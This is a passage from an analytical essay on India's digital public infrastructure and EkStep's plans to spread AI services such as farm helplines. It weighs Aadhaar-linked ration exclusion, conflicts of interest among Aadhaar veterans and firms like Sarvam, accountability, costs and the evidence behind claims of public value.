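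MahaVISTAAR, the farm helpline, typically fails by giving bad advice. EkStep Foundation gives the examples of a wrong dosage and misread crop conditions. A farmer may not discover such an error until the crop is dead, but can ask a neighbour or an agricultural officer before spraying, whereas a family cannot get a second opinion on whether it will receive its ration. The evidence from Jharkhand therefore has little bearing on advice services. It becomes highly relevant if a helpline starts deciding who gets a subsidy, or if the government closes the office where people used to apply.

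### How well do the replies hold up?

At the event covered by Founding Fuel, R. S. Sharma, the former UIDAI head, said that exclusion comes from how Aadhaar is used, not from Aadhaar itself. UIDAI provided a way to confirm identity, and others chose where to require it. The Jharkhand study partly supports him, because exclusion was concentrated among people who had not linked their cards, and the state could have given them more time.

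But failing to read worn fingerprints is a weakness of the check itself, and welfare was an expected use. Governance Now's *The hidden cost of voter-ID link with welfare* (2026) points out that the Aadhaar Act's stated purpose is the "targeted delivery of subsidies, benefits and services". Sharma's argument also applies to the benefits. Aadhaar saves money only through its uses, so anyone who credits it with the savings should also count the exclusion against it.

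UIDAI replies that agencies must not turn people away. *An Architecture for Distributed Digital Identities in the Physical World* (2025) notes that UIDAI has repeatedly reminded agencies that the lack of an Aadhaar number does not justify excluding genuine beneficiaries, and has threatened legal action. In October 2017, UIDAI also told departments that when authentication fails, they should try an iris scan or a phone code, and if those fail too, accept the Aadhaar card itself and record the exception.

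These are good rules, and they would prevent most of the harm if dealers followed them. But in the shops Mudliar describes, a household that fails both the fingerprint and the phone check leaves without grain. UIDAI has also had to repeat its reminders, which suggests that they do not work very well. A dealer who makes an exception may have to explain it later to an inspector, but can blame the machine for a refusal.

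The government may add another check. On 30 October 2026 the minister Rajiv Ranjan Singh said that Aadhaar would no longer be the basis for government schemes, complaining that anyone could get a card within five minutes. After criticism, he clarified that voter ID would be required alongside Aadhaar. Governance Now had found no formal order by 16 November. If each check wrongly excluded 1 percent of people, and the failures were unrelated, requiring both would exclude almost 2 percent. The real increase could be much larger, because a recent revision of the electoral rolls removed about 130 million names.

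EkStep's safety commitments are more promising, at least for advice services. Each diffusion pathway must cover known failures, how the builders handled them, and the conditions for pausing, and must include ways to hold someone accountable. EkStep expects the next organisation to inherit these safeguards and add to them. This would provide some of the feedback that Ramanathan says Aadhaar lacked.

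EkStep does not set a common threshold for pausing a service or say who could force an operator to stop. It also treats speed as the main proof that pathways work. MahaVISTAAR took nine months, a similar service in Ethiopia took three months, and one for the Indian dairy cooperative Amul took three weeks. Reusing code and tests can save much of that time, but a test for dosage errors in Marathi will not catch a mistranslated dosage in an Ethiopian language. Finding such mistakes requires local farmers and time.

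The promise to pause also works differently for benefits. A farmer can usually manage for a week without a helpline, but switching off a system that releases food would leave every recipient hungry. The operator should instead pause the refusals and keep handing out rations while somebody investigates. The state would lose some grain to fraud in the meantime, and an institution would have to absorb that loss for Maruwada's description to be true.

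## Who controls these systems, and are they a public good?

Maruwada wants institutions to carry the risk of AI for its users. How reassuring this is depends on who runs those institutions and whether outsiders can check their work. The Caravan's *The Bangalore Ideology* (2023) accuses Nilekani's circle, which includes Maruwada, of prescribing digital platforms for every part of the state, from healthcare to education.

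### The people and the money

Official biographies confirm that the same few people have held roles across these organisations. Maruwada has sat on government committees for the national school curriculum and for DIKSHA, according to Early Childhood Matters, so he advised the government on a platform that his own foundation had built. Pramod Varma, the former chief architect of Aadhaar, is EkStep's chief technology officer and co-chairs the global Centre for DPI, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Pramod Varma*. An older biography from GERAD, a Canadian research centre, lists him as holding the Aadhaar and EkStep jobs at the same time and as an adviser to the National Payments Corporation of India, which runs UPI.

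Much of the money comes from Nilekani. In 2022 he and Rohini Nilekani gave 360 million rupees to AI4Bharat, a group at IIT Madras that builds AI for Indian languages (IIT Madras, 2022). His total commitment had reached 700 million rupees by June 2025, according to an EkStep announcement reported in Entrepreneur India's *Nandan Nilekani Increases Support to AI4Bharat* (2025). Google's charitable arm has also given $10 million to Networks for Humanity, a foundation Nilekani co-founded, according to Digital Watch's *AI for Social Good Using Technology to Create Real-World Impact* (2026).

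EkStep Foundation names twelve founding members of the pathways programme, though it counts eleven elsewhere in the same note. They include Anthropic, the Gates Foundation, Google's foundation, the UN Development Programme, the governments of Ethiopia, Italy and Kenya, and several research bodies. One of the research bodies is Carnegie India, which published the study behind EkStep's claim that technology is only 30 percent of the work. Another is IIIT-B, a university in Bengaluru where Maruwada co-chairs a centre. The list has no farmers' union, patients' group or other organisation of the people who will use the services.

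EkStep openly tells AI firms that taking part will put their tools to use "at population scale" and increase adoption. That is a legitimate reason to join, but it gives some members an interest in a high count of pathways. EkStep does not say who decides whether a pathway qualifies.

### Shared history or conflict of interest?

Vivek Raghavan, a co-founder of the company Sarvam AI, helped design Aadhaar's technology and later became chief mentor to AI4Bharat, according to SEMICON India's *Vivek Raghavan*. The other founder, Pratyush Kumar, was one of three people leading AI4Bharat when Nilekani's first grant arrived, The Hindu reported. Sarvam's backers include the venture capital firm Peak XV, which published *Sarvam's mission to build a UPI for AI*.

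In March 2025 UIDAI (2025) announced that Sarvam would supply AI voice calls to ask residents about enrolling in Aadhaar or updating their details, including whether anyone overcharged them, and to warn them about suspicious identity checks. Sarvam AI's *Aadhaar activates voice agents for 4 crore Indians* gives the number of people UIDAI needed to reach as 40 million. In early 2026, EkStep ran a trial that gave twenty organisations 500,000 free minutes each of AI phone conversation. EkStep Foundation's *The Partner Ecosystem* lists Sarvam as the technology partner and AI4Bharat as the knowledge partner.

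The links run from Aadhaar through AI4Bharat, a Nilekani-funded laboratory, to Sarvam, a private company, and back to Aadhaar. They would amount to a conflict of interest if somebody with a stake in Sarvam had influenced UIDAI's or EkStep's decision to choose it, or if AI4Bharat had given Sarvam something it withheld from competitors. Nothing in these documents shows either. Business Standard reported that AI4Bharat published its language datasets for anyone to use. UIDAI owns the finished system and keeps it on its own isolated servers, and its agreement with Sarvam runs for one year with an option for a second. EkStep's next voice programme used three other companies.

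The weak point is how Sarvam got the work. UIDAI developed the system under a "volunteer policy", with Sarvam staff volunteering alongside UIDAI's technology centre in Bengaluru. UIDAI did not say in the announcement whether other companies could compete. Using volunteers may save public money, but Sarvam gains experience with a huge public system and a client it can advertise. Without a record of how UIDAI chose Sarvam, outsiders cannot prove or rule out favouritism.

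A similar argument arose years earlier over iSPIRT, a think tank of software entrepreneurs that packaged Aadhaar and related systems as "India Stack" and promoted them to start-ups. Varma and Sanjay Jain, Aadhaar's chief product manager, became involved in iSPIRT. Usha Ramanathan told Scroll.in that people who had set Aadhaar's framework inside government were now building products to exploit it, which she called "a clear case of conflict of interest".

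iSPIRT's volunteers pledge to put the national interest above commercial ones and not to become angel investors in companies that may benefit from their policy work, according to *A Deliberative Policy Ecology Approach* (2026). But Phenomenal World reports that iSPIRT insiders ran or funded many of the firms that sprang up after 2016 to connect businesses to Aadhaar. If both accounts are right, the pledge had large gaps or some people ignored it.

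One former UIDAI team member who moved to such a firm, Khosla Labs, denied any conflict of interest in an interview with Asia Times. About three years had passed between leaving UIDAI and the launch of the firm's Aadhaar product, and UIDAI had said the firm got no special access. These points are a good answer to a charge of personal favours, but Ramanathan's complaint is broader, since designers who expect to work in the industry later may build a system that suits it, even if nobody breaks a rule.

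### Who pays and who profits

In a 2025 essay for Phenomenal World, Mila Samdub, a researcher at the think tank Open Future, makes an argument that does not depend on anyone having acted improperly. It starts with the troubles of India's software exporters. Foreign competitors were hiring away their engineers (IBM went from 5,000 employees in India in 2002 to 130,000 in 2010), and cloud computing needed less of the routine labour the exporters sold. Some entrepreneurs turned to the home market, but in 2013 only 12.3 percent of Indians were online.

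The state helped create the customers that companies lacked. It paid for Aadhaar, pushed people to enrol, and then let companies use the system to sign them up as customers. Mukesh Ambani credited Aadhaar with helping his mobile network, Jio, which at its peak gained a million customers a day. The state has also subsidised UPI since 2018, so companies can take payments without fees. The Caravan's *The New Oil* reported that five companies asked the Supreme Court to preserve Aadhaar because their businesses had "developed entirely as a result" of it.

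Samdub (2026), in *Why digital public infrastructures?*, calls this "derisking", because the public pays for the risky early investment and private firms collect much of the profit. This is not a strong objection by itself, since haulage companies profit from public roads and most people still want roads. Whom the firms choose to serve matters more. Samdub points out that investors have concentrated on rich city-dwellers, for example through ten-minute grocery delivery, and that a venture capital report described the poorest billion Indians as "unmonetizable".

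This is a difficulty for Maruwada's plan, which is meant for the same billion people. Tanuj Bhojwani, as head of EkStep's offshoot People+ai, said in The Hard Copy's *Tanuj Bhojwani, Head, people+ai, on India's AI Future* that for AI to be viable "it has to be a transaction economy". A farmer who wants to know why her cotton leaves are curling may have nothing to buy. If firms lose interest in her, the state or a foundation has to keep paying for the service.

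Samdub also criticises the accountability of the payments corporation that runs UPI, a non-profit company owned by the central bank and a group of banks. It partly regulates its own market, yet it is not covered by India's right-to-information law, which lets citizens demand government records. Phenomenal World traces this structure to a 2011 advisory group under Nilekani and finds it again in DigiYatra, the foundation behind a digital system for air travellers. The accountability objection seems the strongest of those about control, because it holds even if everyone involved is honest. A separate company was also not technically necessary, since Brazil's central bank runs the country's instant-payment system, Pix, itself.

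Government bodies can be secretive too. UIDAI cited confidentiality when it refused to show India's national auditor, the CAG, the tender files for a 19.8 billion rupee contract with HCL Infosystems, though it later handed over the invoices. In 2017, Nilekani replied to critics by agreeing with the headline of Quartz's *Aadhaar is being demonised because it's so transparent* (2017). But Aadhaar is not very transparent if the national auditor cannot see how UIDAI chose a major supplier. Although he had left UIDAI before the audit, Nilekani was its chairman when it signed the HCL contract in 2012.

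### Four tests of public value

IT for Change, an Indian research group, assessed the government's whole strategy in *Recovering the 'Public' in India's Digital Public Infrastructure Strategy* (2025). The group asked whether DPI achieves results the public values, earns trust, meets people's needs and uses resources efficiently, and found that the strategy fell short on all four.

IT for Change based this on two cases. In health, a researcher it interviewed said people could get a COVID-19 vaccination only through a government portal, which automatically gave them a health ID. IT for Change calls such a condition a "data fee". The other case is AgriStack, a government project that links farmers' IDs to land, insurance and weather records. The agriculture ministry signed more than ten agreements with private companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, and IT for Change found a "glaring lack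 of consultation" with farmers. It warned that lenders could use such data to target people in debt.

IT for Change's verdict goes further than its evidence. The organisation did not measure whether patients or farmers were better off, and it describes predatory lending as a risk without giving an example. Its finding about consultation is stronger and also applies to EkStep's programme.

Two of the group's researchers, Anita Gurumurthy and Nandini Chami, came closer to Maruwada's argument in February 2026. In *We Need To Remove The Halo Around AI*, they told Kalia that "diffusion is not an intrinsic public good," citing the harm social media has done to young people. They also said India had partly got the connection between DPI and AI right, and should now make sure smaller organisations benefit. Maruwada and Chitkara treat the spread of AI as the race that counts. The researchers' point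 is a useful correction, because a helpline can spread bad advice as fast as good advice.

### Three meanings of "public good"

Raghavan, Jain and Varma titled an article "India stack-digital infrastructure as public good", which Parsheera (2024) cites in *Stack is the New Black?*. "Public good" has at least three meanings, and India's systems fit some much better than others.

Economists define a public good as something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can be kept from using, such as street lighting. Software developers often use the term for code that anyone may copy and change under an open licence. In everyday speech, it means something that serves the public.

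| | Economist's sense | Open licence | Serves the public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aadhaar | No: UIDAI controls access | No | Most people benefit, but some lose rations |
| UPI | No: users need a bank account | No | Largely yes |
| Sunbird, EkStep's education software | Nearly: anyone can copy the code | Yes | Depends on who runs it |
| AI service on a paid model | No: each answer costs money | Depends on the model | Unproven |

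Aadhaar and UPI are what economists call club goods. One more identity check or payment barely affects other users, but each system's operator decides who can use it.

SFLC.in objects that the layers of India's DPI "largely remain closed-source", despite the government's commitments to open software. It adds that building a system with open-source tools does not make the system open. Since 2015 the government has also required its agencies to publish open interfaces, but these let programmers connect to a system without seeing how it works. When the code is closed, outside engineers cannot examine how the software decides that a worn fingerprint does not match. However, publishing the code would not have got food to a family in Jharkhand, because officials had decided to make the fingerprint check compulsory.

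EkStep's best claim to have built a public good is Sunbird, because another country can copy the code without India losing anything. But DIKSHA, which runs on Sunbird, exposed pupils' records, so open code does not guarantee a well-run service. The Digital Public Goods Alliance (2026), which promotes open technology, calls openness "A Foundation, Not a Finish Line".

Openness can even work against the public. IT for Change argues that governments should not offer data as a "free-for-all public good", because powerful companies would capture most of the value. It wants licences that set conditions on use. Such a licence would make farm data less of a public good in the economic sense, but farmers might benefit more from it.

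A paid AI model is furthest from the economist's definition of a public good, because every answer uses computing power that somebody must buy. EkStep offered its partners voice AI for less than one rupee a minute. If each of Maharashtra's 16 million farmers made one three-minute call a week, the calls would cost about 2.5 billion rupees a year, or under $30 million, at one rupee a minute. A large state can afford that, but somebody would have to pay it every year to keep the service running. At the February summit, Nilekani himself said that the cost of running AI had to fall dramatically.

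EkStep tells funders that their money will build "permanent public goods". This fairly describes a playbook or a set of tests that anyone can download, but not the helpline itself.

### Nine months, three months, three weeks

EkStep's main evidence that pathways work is the fall in building time from MahaVISTAAR to the Ethiopian service and then to Sarlaben, Amul's adviser for dairy farmers. MahaVISTAAR took nine months and Sarlaben took three weeks. EkStep describes this as "97% faster", but the reduction is about 92 percent. The mistake is small, and EkStep's broader claim of "over 90%" is correct.

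The cause of the speed-up is harder to establish. EkStep's David Menezes told StratNewsGlobal that Amul was quicker partly because its data was already well organised. The cooperative already records 2 billion milk transactions a year, so it might have launched quickly without any playbook. Its project also began with a request from the prime minister, which may have sped up decisions. Menezes credits the reused safety rules and system design too, which is plausible, but three projects in such different settings cannot show how much each factor contributed.

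Fewer animal deaths, lower spending on pesticide or higher income would be better evidence of benefit to farmers than speed or user numbers. EkStep's note cites no independent evaluation of any of these outcomes. EkStep says that Sarlaben serves 3.6 million farmers, but it gives the same number for all the farmers in the Amul system, so the figure seems to count everyone who could use the service.

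Other projects have at least reported such results. At the same February session, Sunil Wadhwani said that an AI tool that listens to coughs had raised detection of tuberculosis cases by 25 percent nationally. This is a developer's own figure, but a health department could check it. The gap also extends beyond EkStep. *The Digital Public Infrastructure Map* (Fetter, Rao and Eaves, 2025) concluded that there is "still much to be done" to assess whether DPI works.

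### Do shared systems reduce dependence on a few companies?

Varma discussed the charge that "a small group of technocrats have hijacked the agenda" on the podcast Ex Machina (*Platforms for Society*, 2020). The host presents Aadhaar's designers as volunteers, which may answer the suspicion that they did it for money but does not give the public a way to choose or remove them.

Varma and others make a stronger case in their published work on DPI, which Schoemaker cites. They argue that shared systems with open standards let a state control the technology its people depend on, instead of having to hand that control to foreign suppliers. EkStep applies the idea to AI. It contrasts a "race to the bottom", in which private capital profits from advertising and extraction, with a deliberate effort to share the lessons from each deployment. Menezes likewise wants public data platforms to replace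 proprietary tools controlled by a handful of companies.

UPI is good evidence for this, and Samdub, a critic, accepts that it and Pix displaced the duopoly of Visa and Mastercard. But Samdub points out that India and Brazil were largely cash economies at the time, so the established companies were weak there. The companies that supply AI chips and cloud computing are not weak, and India's approach to DPI mostly doesn't address that hardware. EkStep's contrast between two races is also too simple, because Google, whose foundation helps lead the "race to the top", earns most of its money from advertising.

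The language models may be easier to replace. Kapur and Narayanan note that open-source models often trail the best ones by only months and are good enough for most public services, so they advise governments to adapt those models to local needs. Nilekani said at the summit that if a better weather model appears, an open farm network can add it and pass the benefit to ten million farmers at once.

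Open software can still come with conditions. India helps other countries adopt MOSIP, an open-source identity system derived from Aadhaar. Its promoters recommend it as a way to avoid being tied to one supplier, but Samdub reports that Indian grants for MOSIP require recipients to hire Indian companies to install it. For the pathways, much will depend on the contracts. Maharashtra can dismiss an AI supplier and keep the helpline running if the state owns its farm data, safety tests and call records. If the supplier owns them, the state will depend on that company, even if EkStep publishes the playbook openly.
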